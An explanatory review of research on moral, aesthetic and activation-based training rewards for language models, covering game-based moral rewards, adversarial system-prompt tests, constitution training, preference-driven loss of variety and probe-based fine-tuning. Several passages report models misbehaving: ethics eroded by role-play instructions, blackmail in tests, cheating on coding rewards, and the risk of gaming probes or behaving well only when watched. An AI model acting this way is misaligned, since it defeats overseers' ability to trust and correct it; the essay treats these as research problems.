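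The names of the actions also affected the model's choices. When Tennant and colleagues swapped the meanings of "action1" and "action2" after training, the model couldn't adjust properly. It also tended to repeat its learned pattern of choices when unrelated prompts offered the same two labels with no points at stake. The researchers describe these choices as consistent with the model's moral values, but a habit of favouring one label could also explain them.

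*Pedagogical Games* reports wider transfer. Training a model on numerical games, with no moral language, reduced harmful actions by up to 35% in unrelated interactive settings. This worked only with public goods games, in which each member of a group decides how much to contribute to a shared pot, and only when the game's difficulty suited the model's ability. Two-player reciprocity games did not have this effect, so the prisoner's dilemma may be a poor choice for training.

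Tennant and colleagues favour such rewards mainly because they are transparent. Collecting people's choices between answers is expensive, the people may not be representative, and nobody writes down the values that the model learns from them, whereas a formula can be inspected. In slides for the paper, Tennant and colleagues place moral rewards between hard rules, which generalise poorly and can contradict each other, and learned preferences, which models can exploit. However, somebody must write a reward for each environment. The utilitarian reward also requires knowing what everyone else gained, whereas the deontological one needs only a record of the opponent's last move.

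### Rewards for moral reasoning

If a formula can identify the best action, developers could simply train a model on examples of that action. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) used economic formulas to calculate what a selfish player and a morally motivated player would do in a version of the prisoner's dilemma, then fine-tuned GPT-4o on those answers.

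An and Du (2026) object in *MoralReason* that a model can memorise such examples without learning the principle behind them. They also think Tennant and colleagues' test games were too similar to the training game to prove much. Their own study used realistic dilemmas and rewarded the model's reasoning as well as its choice.

They started with 680 dilemmas that human annotators had found ambiguous, each with two possible actions. In one, the reader must decide whether to kill a wounded enemy soldier who will soon be able to fight again. Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned through every dilemma using utilitarianism, deontology and virtue ethics, which is based on what a person of good character would do, and chose an action under each framework. For the wounded soldier, it chose killing under utilitarianism and refusing to kill under the other two.

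An and Du then trained a separate four-billion-parameter model for each of the three points of view, using 119 dilemmas on which those views disagreed. An answer scored +3 for choosing the action that matched the model's assigned view, −1 for choosing the other and −3 if the choice was unclear. The reasoning scored a further 0.3 for each word from a list associated with that view, up to a maximum of 2.

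An and Du argue that the cap prevents a model from merely sounding moral. It ensures that the right choice scores at least 3 and the wrong one at most 1. But their training method compares four answers to the same dilemma. If all four make the wrong choice, the answer with the most approved words still scores best, so training can reinforce the vocabulary alone.

The researchers tested the models on 50 other dilemmas without mentioning any moral theory in the prompt. The scores in each row add up to about 1.

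| Model | Utilitarian score | Deontological score | Virtue ethics score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before moral training | 0.207 | 0.207 | 0.586 |
| After utilitarian training | 0.964 | 0.014 | 0.022 |
| After deontological training | 0.265 | 0.657 | 0.079 |

An and Du used an exponential formula to convert rates of agreement into scores, so a score of 0.964 does not mean that the model made the utilitarian choice 96.4% of the time. The formula can make moderate differences look large. They also reported each model's best score on the test dilemmas from any point in training. The deontological model peaked halfway through training and then got worse.

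Training for virtue ethics never improved on the starting score of 0.586. An and Du suggest that the model already favoured virtue ethics, so there was little left to teach it. That could explain a small gain, but the score fell during training.

The way success was measured may be part of the problem. With three theories and only two actions, at least two theories must agree on every dilemma. Claude's choices for virtue ethics and deontology were similar overall. If the two theories often agree, a model that learned virtue ethics perfectly would also raise its deontological score, and the total would be split between the two scores. This would also help explain why utilitarian training appeared to work best.

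### Moral rewards under adversarial instructions

A model that behaves well in an ordinary test may behave unethically when told to. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (Singh, 2026) tested this by extending Tennant and colleagues' experiment to larger models and putting adversarial instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation. It used five kinds of adversarial instruction, all meant to persuade the model to set ethics aside, for example by giving it an unscrupulous character to play.

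Singh trained models on the prisoner's dilemma with different rewards. One combined the model's points from the game with a moral reward for its action. Another combined those points with a score from 0 to 4 for the model's moral reasoning, assigned by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Singh tested the models on short stories with four possible actions, rated from 0 to 1 for qualities such as harm and deception, where lower scores were more ethical. The main measure was how much the average score worsened under adversarial instructions.

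Singh's first experiment used 30 stories. The second used 205 and included adversarial instructions in a quarter of the training episodes. These are the results for Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters:

| Reward in training | Worsening, first experiment | Worsening, second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.162 | 0.175 |
| Game points only | 0.153 | Not tested |
| Points and moral action | 0.032 | 0.045 |
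| Points and moral reasoning | 0.031 | 0.030 |
| Random numbers from 0 to 4 | Not tested | 0.168 |

As a control, models trained with the random reward saw the same kinds of adversarial instructions and went through the same kind of training, but they resisted no better than the untrained model. So neither practice with the instructions nor further training alone explains the improvement. However, Singh did not test a judge that scored something unrelated to morality, so some of the benefit may come from imitating the general style that Claude prefers.

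The result for the action reward is harder to explain. Gemma already cooperated in more than 95% of rounds before training, so the reward had very little to correct. In the second experiment, only 10 of 3,040 responses qualified for a positive action reward, yet the model became much more resistant. Singh suggests that a few consistent signals can steer training in a useful direction. Some feature of rare rewards, rather than their moral content, may also have produced part of the effect. Comparison with the random reward can't rule this out because that reward was given every time.

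Moral training gave the least protection against instructions to play a named fictional character. In the first experiment, the 27-billion-parameter model's score under this instruction was 0.265 without training and 0.125 with the reasoning reward, compared with 0.032 under normal conditions. The nine-billion-parameter models resisted the other four kinds of instruction well but almost completely failed to resist this one. In the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the average worsening fell from 0.046 to 0.027, but this difference could be due to chance.

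The larger Gemma model also got worse at judging right and wrong. On 200 questions from an existing ethics test, which asked whether an action was wrong or an excuse was reasonable, its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 66.5% with either moral reward. Training on game points alone left it at 77.5%. The model still gave clear answers, so the drop reflects changed judgements rather than badly formatted text. The nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.0% with the action reward and to 83.5% with the reasoning reward.

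The two-billion-parameter model seemed to learn moral language more than moral action from the reasoning reward. The judge gave nearly the same score to everything the model wrote, with a standard deviation of only 0.01. This is a problem because, in the formula for the ideal solution, equal rewards multiply every answer's probability by the same number, and dividing by the normalising constant Z cancels the change. Under adversarial instructions, the model's score worsened by 0.057 with the reasoning reward and 0.037 with the action reward.

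The gap between the two rewards narrowed to 0.015 at nine billion parameters and disappeared at 27 billion, as the judge's scores became more varied. Singh concludes that tests on small models may underestimate rewards for reasoning. Three models are too few to establish a trend, and Singh never checked the judge's scores against human moral judgements. A model of any size could still learn to use phrases that the judge scores highly.

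### Turning written principles into training signals

These experiments used one game or three philosophical theories, but a company training a general assistant needs guidance for situations that nobody has listed. Anthropic's guidance is a long document written mainly for the model itself. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the company wants from Claude. It has final authority, so all other training should agree with it.

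The constitution contains a few absolute prohibitions but generally prefers good judgement to strict rules. It accepts that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but objects that they fail in unforeseen cases and that training on a narrow rule can teach a broader lesson than intended. If developers trained Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this didn't serve the person, Claude might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about helping people. In a simple case of a reward teaching the wrong lesson, Tennant and colleagues' utilitarian model learned to cooperate even when cooperation did harm.

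A document of this kind isn't a number, so developers have to convert it into something they can train on. Kutasov and colleagues explain how Anthropic does this using documents, example conversations and reinforcement learning.

To produce conversations in which Claude advises people on ethical dilemmas, researchers divided the constitution into sections and had a model invent situations relevant to each, such as a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. The model drafted the user's question, improved it and wrote an answer. It then reread the relevant section and revised the answer to fit it better. This revision made the largest difference. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of tests involving blackmail and similar temptations. When the researchers kept the revision but didn't improve the questions, the rate was 2%.

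The existing reward model was a poor substitute for the constitution. Using it to select examples of Claude resisting temptation worked less well than having another model check that Claude had resisted, which had itself brought only a small improvement. The researchers think the reward model, like Claude at the time, was poor at recognising good behaviour by an AI acting independently.

Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents about it than from the same information in question-and-answer form. Kutasov and colleagues suggest that this is because models are used to learning facts from documents, while conversations mainly teach them how to use what they know. However, models gave answers closer to the constitution when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think.

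Reinforcement learning follows training on the documents and conversations. Anthropic's earlier safety training lacked tools, so the researchers added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the exercises and kept the user's requests the same. The exercises never required the tools, but the models improved faster on the tests of independent action.

Anthropic's approach therefore combines a moral reward with the changes to training text favoured by Maini, Tice and their colleagues. The two can reinforce each other. Under the formula, a reward of 1 for kindness with β = 0.5 lowers the probability of cruelty from 0.60 to 0.17. If documents first lower that probability to 0.30, the same reward lowers it to 0.05. This fits Kutasov and colleagues' finding that models trained on the constitution kept their advantage through reinforcement learning.

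That reinforcement learning used exercises aimed at preventing harm. Developers also reward models for completing other tasks, such as writing code that passes tests, and a model may earn the reward by cheating. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat in exercises that encourage cheating. They say developers still need a way to ensure that the rewards are consistent with the constitution.

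## Aesthetic rewards and the objection to a single standard of taste

Developers can also use rewards to train a model to write well. Tennant and colleagues could calculate a moral reward from the moves in a game, but nobody has a formula for a good poem, so an aesthetic reward usually has to come from people's judgements. People disagree about art, so it is unclear whose taste the model should learn.

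### Why prediction is a poor guide to quality

The pseudonymous writer Gwern made an early case for aesthetic rewards in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, an account of experiments from 2019 and 2020. A model that writes one word at a time imitates bad work along with good, and its plausible sentences can add up to a piece with no theme.

The prediction loss covers a whole work, since the losses on all the tokens add up to the negative logarithm of the probability of the entire text. But it gives every token equal weight, so a model can reach a low loss and still be bad at endings. In a novel of 140,000 tokens, a final scene of 1,400 tokens contributes about 1% of the loss if it is as predictable as the rest, even though the book's success may depend on it.

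A developer could try to solve this with labels like those in Korbak and colleagues' conditional training, marking each poem in the training text with a star rating and then asking the model for five stars. Gwern doubted that this would work, because quality is much subtler than genre or an author's style.

### A loss function for novels

In principle, several people could read every novel that a model writes and average their scores. This would be very slow, and the scores would provide no gradient. One proposal replaces the readers with trained models:

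1. A language model learns to write by predicting the text of existing novels.
2. A second model learns to predict reviews of a novel, or literature students' dissertations about it, from the novel's text.
3. Crowdworkers rate how favourable the reviews are, and a third model learns to predict their ratings.

The second and third models together predict a score for a new novel, and developers use that score to train the first model. The plan is economical because the crowdworkers read only reviews, many of which critics have already written.

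Memory was once a serious obstacle because many models could use only the last 512 tokens, but current models can read a whole novel. Time is a harder problem, since readers may not know for years whether a book has changed them, and part of a great novel's value comes from ideas that a culture later attaches to it. An average score also hides disagreement, so a novel that half its readers love and half hate may score the same as one that everybody finds passable. And because the score is a proxy, the first model might learn to write whatever the predicted reviewers would praise.

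### An early failure with folk tunes

Gwern tried a simpler version of this idea with a small GPT-2 model trained on folk tunes in ABC notation, which represents music as text. He listened to pairs of the model's tunes and chose the better one in each pair. He then trained a reward model to predict his choices and used reinforcement learning to train GPT-2 to produce tunes that the reward model scored highly.

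He spent more than 40 hours over three months rating about 7,400 pairs. In a final blind test, he preferred the new model's tunes in 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44%, so the training brought no improvement. Cleaning the training data had made a clearer difference. The model also kept collapsing into tunes that repeated one or two notes, which suggests that the reward model gave high scores to bad music.

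Gwern mainly suspects that he had too few ratings, since OpenAI needed up to 60,000 for some tasks with the same method. Each rating also gave the reward model little information, because he compared unrelated tunes, whereas OpenAI compared different continuations of the same passage. A script marked broken or repetitive tunes as losers, and these ratings outnumbered his own by more than two to one. The reward model may have learned to recognise errors in the notation instead of good music. Disagreement between raters can't explain the failure, because Gwern was the only human rater.

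Researchers now have far more data. *StoryAlign* (2026) describes an existing collection of 43,827 pairs of creative texts with human preferences. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) introduces a dataset of 317 million judgements on 2.8 million texts. The judgements cover seven fields, including fiction, humour and mathematics, and come from the people who decide what counts as good work in each field, such as editors, juries and voters.

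### Three rewards for creative writing

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, changed DPO so that the most creative examples count most. For each prompt with a better and a worse answer, the loss is

loss = −w × ln σ(β ln[p(better)/p₀(better)] − β ln[p(worse)/p₀(worse)])

w = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

Here p is the new model's probability for an answer, p₀ is the starting model's, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). In ordinary DPO, w is 1. The loss falls as the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one.

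The four scores describe only the better answer, and each runs from 0 to 1:

- Diversity is its average difference in meaning from the other preferred answers to the same prompt.
- Novelty compares how far apart in meaning its words are with the same figure for those other answers.
- Surprise is its perplexity according to another language model.
- Quality is its score from an existing reward model.

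A pair with w = 0.9 has three times the weight of a pair with w = 0.3. The method doesn't reward originality alone, because an original answer that raters liked less is still the worse answer in its pair. The novelty score ignores the direction of the difference, so an answer whose words are unusually close in meaning also counts as novel.

Ismayilzada and colleagues trained models on answers to psychological tests of creativity, such as thinking of new uses for an object. At least two people rated each answer, and the researchers kept only those on which the raters fully agreed, so the models never learned from cases where tastes differed.

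They trained two models with seven and eight billion parameters. Emphasising novelty, diversity or surprise raised the score for that property with little loss of quality, but they used the same formulas to calculate both the training weights and the test scores. On a separate benchmark, the models set a record for novelty, although a model given only supervised fine-tuning scored higher for quality.

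People also made 320 blind comparisons of sentence completions. The version trained for novelty, diversity and surprise beat all four comparison models, including GPT-4o. Adding the quality score made it do slightly worse. The test used only four prompts, with about 16 comparisons for each pair of models.

Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, need no ratings for training. Their model reads a summary of a novel so far, notes on the characters, the previous chapter and a short synopsis of the next one. It then writes a detailed plan for the next chapter. The reward depends on how much the plan helps a frozen copy of the model to predict the chapter that the author really wrote:

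improvement = 100 × (1 − perplexity with the plan / perplexity without it)

The reward is 0 if a plan improves perplexity by less than 0.05%, 0.5 for an improvement of 0.05% to 1%, 0.9 for 1% to 2%, and 1 for anything higher. A plan that lowers perplexity from 20 to 19.7, a 1.5% improvement, earns 0.9. This is still a form of prediction, with published novelists setting the standard, but it rewards a plan for the whole chapter instead of a single token.

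Gurung and Lapata trained a seven-billion-parameter planner on 22 recent novels and tested it on four others. The table shows how often judges who worked in creative writing would prefer a chapter from the trained planner, according to a statistical model of their choices.

| Quality judged | Compared with no plan (%) | Compared with an untrained model's plan (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plot | 52.9 | 62.5 |
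| Characters | 46.7 | 61.5 |
| Creativity | 81.2 | 70.6 |
| Language | 80.0 | 58.8 |
| Overall | 76.5 | 64.7 |

Each comparison used only 20 pairs of chapters, so many of these leads could be due to chance. Variety within a chapter barely changed, with 33.2% unique words compared with 32.7% for chapters without a plan. The correlation between the improvement in perplexity and the judges' preferences was 0.33, which modestly supports treating better prediction as a sign of better writing. In early trials, judges almost always preferred the author's real chapter to any model's.

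In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) trained an AI judge that explains its reasons before choosing between two stories. They started with over 4,000 pairs of stories rated by professional screenwriters and added pairs on which several AI models agreed. The judge received +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. To focus training on what the judge had not yet learned, they multiplied the reward by 1.5 for confident mistakes and uncertain correct answers, and by 0.5 for confident correct answers.

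During training, the story model wrote several versions of each story, and one was picked at random as a reference. Every other version received a reward of +1 if the judge preferred it to the reference and −1 if not.

On 500 new pairs, the judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time, compared with 54.1% for a conventional reward model that gives only a score. The 68.3% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often two screenwriters would agree with each other.

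People then compared stories written for 300 new prompts. They preferred the trained model's story to one from the same model before reinforcement learning in 72.4% of comparisons and preferred the earlier model's story in 17.5%. The rest were ties. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the trained model won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%. It also won 62.7% against a version trained with the conventional reward model, so the better judge led to better stories. But these comparisons can't show whether the model had started to write the same kind of story every time.

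### How preference training narrows a model's range

Training on preferences can make a model's output much less varied even if the raters are a perfect sample of its readers. Suppose 60% of readers prefer a happy ending and 40% a sad one, and the starting model writes each ending half the time. Reward models usually treat the probability that a reader prefers one answer to another as the sigmoid of the difference between their rewards, so the happy ending's reward is higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

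The ideal solution multiplies each ending's probability by exp(r/β). With β = 1, the model writes happy endings 60% of the time, which matches the share of readers who prefer them. With β = 0.1, it writes them 98% of the time, and readers who prefer sad endings almost never get one.

Raters' liking for familiar text adds to the problem. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people tend to favour answers that a base model finds more likely, even when the alternatives are equally correct. Suppose this adds α × ln p₀(y) to the reward and all the answers are otherwise equally good. The ideal solution then becomes

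p*(y) = p₀(y)^(1 + α/β) / Z

When α equals β, training squares every probability and rescales the results so they add up to one. If the starting model gives 30% of its heroes one name and splits the rest evenly among seven others, the most common name's share rises to 56%.

Some repeated details come directly from the training data. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. It also describes a study in which fine-tuning on examples preserved variety but DPO reduced it. After preference training, all the answers to a given question had the same meaning for 40–79% of the questions in a truthfulness test. Such uniformity is not a fault when a question has one correct answer, so fiction is a better test of lost variety.

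*Narrative Flattening* (Li, Zhu et al., 2026) compared fiction written by four versions of the 32-billion-parameter model OLMo, saved at successive stages of training. Each version continued the same human stories, including 3,023 from *The New Yorker*. The researchers measured how unevenly a story moves between topics, since human writers often stay with a subject and then change it abruptly. They also measured how much style varied from one story to another.

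| Source of the continuation | Unevenness of topic changes | Variation in style (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human author | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

Preference training only partly explains the loss of stylistic variation. The largest drop came with supervised fine-tuning, although the prompt format also changed at that point. Reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check made little further difference. The base model's style had varied far more than human writing does, so some narrowing brought it closer to human writing before DPO narrowed it too far.

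Emotion followed the same pattern. Conflict appeared in about 20% of human authors' sentences, 47% of the base model's and 7.5% of the final model's. Differences between kinds of fiction also shrank. Sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity were 17.8 percentage points more common in *The New Yorker* than in amateur stories from a public website, but the largest gap between the final model's versions was 3.3 points. Li, Zhu and colleagues did not test whether readers find the narrower writing worse.

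An AI judge may still prefer familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI judges favour text they find easy to predict. In its own experiments, post-training made models' writing more predictable but barely changed their taste as judges. Rewarding unpredictability alone would not solve the problem, since very improbable text is often incoherent.

*CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) restored some variety without an aesthetic reward by teaching a model to insert a marker that starts a passage written more like a base model's text. People rated the model's stories as more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. The stories were at least as varied as those from systems that combine several models, with no loss of quality.

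### Guo and colleagues' objection

The most direct attack on a single standard of taste is *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026), which objects to training image generators on average preferences. It argues that this serves "an imaginary, abstract person" at the expense of real users, some of whom want images that most people would find ugly. Expressionism and abstract art were both rejected at first, and Dada artists used ugliness to protest against war.

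Guo and colleagues report that HPSv3, a reward model for images, gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while typical polished AI images score 10 to 15. Their conference poster reports an even lower score of 1.73 for Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*. About 10,000 real artworks also scored well below AI images.

These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because the reward models were trained mainly on photographs and AI images, and their training data may have included few paintings. Guo and colleagues reply that the cause doesn't matter, since a generator trained on such scores will learn to avoid the paintings' styles.

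Their main experiment avoids this problem by using only AI images. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each one to include two to four features that raters usually dislike, such as blur, gloom or clashing colours. One rewritten caption described a barely visible red bus on a dim street that suggested loneliness. Ten image generators then produced one image from each original caption and one from each rewritten caption.

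The researchers tested whether reward models could identify which of the two images better fitted the rewritten caption. Another AI model supplied the correct answers, and its choices closely matched those of human judges. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| Model | Trained on preferences | Correct choices (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP | No | 96.5 |
| CLIP | No | 91.3 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1 |
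| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | 38.1 |

BLIP and CLIP, the starting points for several of the reward models, measure only how well an image matches a text. Their success shows that the captions were not too hard to understand. PickScore's result suggests that training on preferences can do less damage than it did in HPSv3.

HPSv3 was also biased against negative emotions. When a caption called for an angry face, it scored the angry version higher than the happy one only 19% of the time, compared with 96% for BLIP.

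The generators showed a similar bias. DanceFlux is a version of the generator Flux, trained partly on HPSv2.1 scores. About 64% of the time, its image for the rewritten caption fitted that caption no better than its ordinary image did. The rewritten captions asked for unattractive images, but they lowered the conventional quality of DanceFlux's images by only 1.1 points on HPSv3, compared with 3.2 for Flux. For political subjects such as war and pollution, DanceFlux tended to produce polished pictures without the criticism.

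Not every generator trained for aesthetic appeal showed this effect. Playground changed its images about as much as the model it came from. Flux Krea, which its developers trained on their own taste, followed the unusual captions better than any other version of Flux. This might suggest that training on one specific taste does less harm than training on an average one, but Krea also started from a different base model.

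### The case for an average, and user control

A defender of these reward models can reply that an average preference is real and useful. If someone types "a dog on a beach" without mentioning style, the developer knows nothing else about them, so what most people like is a sensible guess. Guo and colleagues accept that such an average exists and that a model may follow it by default, but they object when it overrides an explicit request. Once a user has asked for a dim, lonely street, the average is no longer the best guess of what they want.

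It seems that a model can follow such requests without producing worse ordinary images. The rewritten captions changed the scores of Google's Nano Banana the most, by 9.4 points on HPSv3, yet its ordinary images averaged 12.1.

Guo and colleagues also dispute the defence that aesthetic training keeps users safe and prevents technical faults. They argue that grief, decay and political criticism are not dangerous in themselves. Of the features they tested, they say only lack of clarity could count as a technical fault, and artists often use blur deliberately.

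They want users to be able to adjust the strength of aesthetic training or switch it off, through the prompt or through small add-ons to the model. They also call for rewards that recognise unconventional styles, more varied raters, and disclosure of what developers reward. More varied raters would not help much if developers still averaged their ratings into one score.

A strength control would help in the story-endings example, since raising β from 0.1 to 1 would reduce happy endings from 98% to 60%. But a reader who wants only sad endings would still be badly served, because the control weakens the influence of the average taste without replacing it with the reader's own.

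Separate rewards for different groups of readers might work better than a single reward. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) modelled each reader's preferences from features of the texts and found two main groups. General readers mostly fell into one, while an audience that included literature students was split between the two. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest adapting rewards to the kind of fiction, or including more literary writing in the preference data, but they tested neither. Training on unpopular tastes can lead to harmful behaviour elsewhere, so developers who train on minority tastes would also need to check for it.

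## Using a model's internal activations in its training objective

Moral and aesthetic rewards mostly score what a model writes or does. If the reward is based on the answer, two models that give the same honest answer get the same score, even if one would give it in any situation and the other only during a test.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, argues in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that activations may make some criteria much easier to specify, such as whether a model did something for the right reasons, or whether it behaved well only because it knew someone was watching. *The Future of Aligning Deep Learning systems* (2026) adds that a capable enough model could produce high-scoring outputs whatever its motives, so high scores don't show what process produced the outputs.

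### Three ways to train on activations

A developer with a probe for toxicity can add its score to the loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used this formula:

L = L_prediction + λ × p(h)

Here h is one layer's activations, averaged over the text, and p(h) is the probe's estimate of the probability that the text is toxic. For a linear probe, p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where w and b stay fixed while the model trains. The gradient of p(h) with respect to the activations is p(1 − p)w, so each training step pushes the activations in the direction opposite to w. The loss falls whenever the probe's score falls, whether or not the model's behaviour improves.

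The developer can instead use the score as a reward. Reinforcement learning then makes answers that the probe rates as toxic less likely, but no gradient passes through the probe. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026), a review of this research, describes a proof by Taufeeque and colleagues that standard reinforcement learning puts no direct pressure on the activations that the probe reads. These activations can still change indirectly as the model's writing changes.

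Developers can also alter the activations themselves during fine-tuning, for example by removing the part that represents an unwanted concept. This requires no score and no change to the loss function.

Wehner and Fritz compared the probe loss with a method that passes no gradients through the probe. For the second method, they had a one-billion-parameter model write five replies to each toxic comment, then used the replies that the probe rated least and most toxic as a preference pair for DPO. They trained new probes on each finished model. The table gives these probes' AUC, the chance that a probe rates a random toxic example above a random harmless one.

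| Training | Toxic replies to 100 prompts | AUC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on toxic comments | 38 | 0.958 |
| The same, with the probe's score in the loss | 35 | 0.973 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by a text classifier | 11 | 0.770 |
| DPO, pairs chosen by the probe | 14 | 0.926 |

The original model gave 22 or 23 toxic replies. Adding the probe's score to the loss prevented only three of the extra toxic replies that fine-tuning caused, which could easily be chance, and increasing the score's weight by up to 1,000 times did not consistently help. Choosing pairs with the probe worked much better, and choosing them with the text classifier worked slightly better still, as we would expect for a quality visible in the text. Oddly, training with the text classifier reduced the accuracy of new probes more than training with a probe did. But Wehner and Fritz ran each experiment only once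 and describe the results as noisy.

### Rewarding a model for correcting false claims

Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used probes to reduce hallucinations, which are false claims that a model presents as fact. Checking a long answer is expensive because the checker may have to search the web for every claim. They used an expensive checker to train four probes, then used the probes as a cheap substitute:

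1. Gemma 3, a model with 12 billion parameters, wrote long answers to questions on subjects such as law and biology. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with access to web search, picked out the factual claims and labelled each one as supported or hallucinated.
2. The researchers used these labels to train one probe to locate claims and another to estimate the probability that a claim is false.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to decide in a separate context whether to maintain, retract or correct it, and then write a suitable reply.
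4. Gemini graded examples of these replies. The researchers trained two more probes to predict the grades, one for retractions and one for corrections.
5. Reinforcement learning then rewarded Gemma's replies. The reward was the relevant probe's score multiplied by ratings for legibility and for staying on topic, so a garbled reply earned little even if the probe scored it highly.

The reward probes ran on a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The model in training generated a reply, the frozen copy processed it, and the probes scored the copy's activations. The model could therefore affect its reward only through the text it generated. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses the same safeguard when training models to generate tasks.

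Because this safeguard runs the probe on a frozen copy, the probe score can't reward a model for having the right reasons for its reply. Two models that write the same reply to the same claim get the same score, whatever happens inside them. The probe is in effect a judge of text that takes little compute and uses information from the frozen copy's activations.

The complete system hallucinated 58% less than the original Gemma, but most of this reduction came from the correction process. Whenever the probes flagged a claim, the system generated 32 replies, used the reward probes to help choose the best one, and inserted it into the answer before Gemma continued. Resolving false claims accounted for 13 of the 58 percentage points, and the effect of the inserted corrections on the rest of the answer accounted for 35. Training made the model itself only 10% less likely to hallucinate. When the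 corrections weren't inserted into the answer, the total reduction was 31%. The untrained Gemma achieved about the same reduction when it had the same monitor and inserted its own corrections.

The trained model made an average of 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so making fewer claims doesn't account for its 10%. Its scores on nine of ten general tests stayed within about one point of the original's, but its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 69.2 to 67.2. Scoring the first 300 training steps with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for the checker, Gemini with web search.

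One result supports the idea that activations contain information missing from a model's words. When the probes were used to pick the best of 256 replies, their picks succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often than picks based on Gemma's own ratings from 1 to 10. However, the probes had an advantage because they were trained on Gemini's grades and Gemma was not.

Prasad and colleagues then tested whether the probes still worked on the trained model's own activations. The reward probes chose equally successful replies whether they read the trained model's activations or the frozen copy's, though this test used a single run. The probes that flag false claims also remained useful. About 85% of the claims they flagged were false, and they caught 56% of all false claims. Before training, the claim-checking probe had an AUC of 0.94, but that is a different measure, so these figures don't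 show whether the probe became less accurate.

The researchers conclude that, in this case, it was easier for the model to learn the intended behaviour than to get around the probe, but that further training might change this. Gemini supplied both the training labels and the final grades. The researchers checked samples by hand, but any consistent mistakes by Gemini could have affected both.

### Learning mathematics without pirate speech

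Goodfire announced *Features as Rewards* as its first concrete demonstration of "intentional design", its plan to use interpretability to control what a model learns from each example. The plan's main principle, explained in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, is not to fight gradient descent, the process of small corrections that lowers the loss.

The essay's example is a text that solves mathematics problems in pirate speech. Ordinary training on many such texts makes a model better at mathematics but also makes it talk like a pirate. Goodfire uses a sparse autoencoder to separate these effects. The autoencoder breaks activations into many directions, each with a plain-language label. Goodfire then measures how strongly each direction is active and how far the gradient points along it. This produces a list of what the model would learn from the text, which in this example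 also includes encouraging language and phrases beginning with "So".

Goodfire says that deleting the pirate directions from the gradient fails because the model finds another way to represent pirate speech. The gradient of the prediction loss helps explain why. If the model gives a pirate word a probability of 0.05, the gradient on that word's score is 0.05 − 1, or −0.95. Deleting one direction doesn't reduce this error, so training continues to push the probability up through other directions.

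Preventative steering reduces the error itself. During fine-tuning, the developer adds to the activations a vector that makes the model show the unwanted trait, and removes the vector after training. If the vector raised the pirate word's probability to 0.90, the gradient would shrink to −0.10, and training would push the model's parameters only slightly towards pirate speech.

Concept ablation fine-tuning does the opposite, by removing the unwanted concept from the activations throughout fine-tuning. If v is a direction of length one that represents the concept, the activations h become

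h′ = h − (h·v)v

For example, if h is (3, 4) and v is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The model then has to fit the training data without using the direction v.

Nanda, who worked on concept ablation, thinks such methods work best when a model could fit the training data in more than one way. Developers can use them against emergent misalignment, for instance, because a model can fit a narrow set of harmful examples without becoming harmful in general. The intervention only has to make the model favour the narrow behaviour over the general one. Pirate speech is a harder case because it appears in the text that the model must predict. Goodfire says suitable algorithms exist and names both techniques as inspirations, but the essay reports no results for the pirate example.

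In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on French text in a cipher that shifts each letter, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. Their method attaches frozen extra parameters that already produce the unwanted trait, then removes them after training. The model learned to write ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, even though it saw no unencoded French during this training.

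Across nine experiments, preventative steering was one of the better existing methods for suppressing the unwanted trait while keeping the wanted one. Concept ablation did worse on average. Riché and colleagues' own methods did best, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much.

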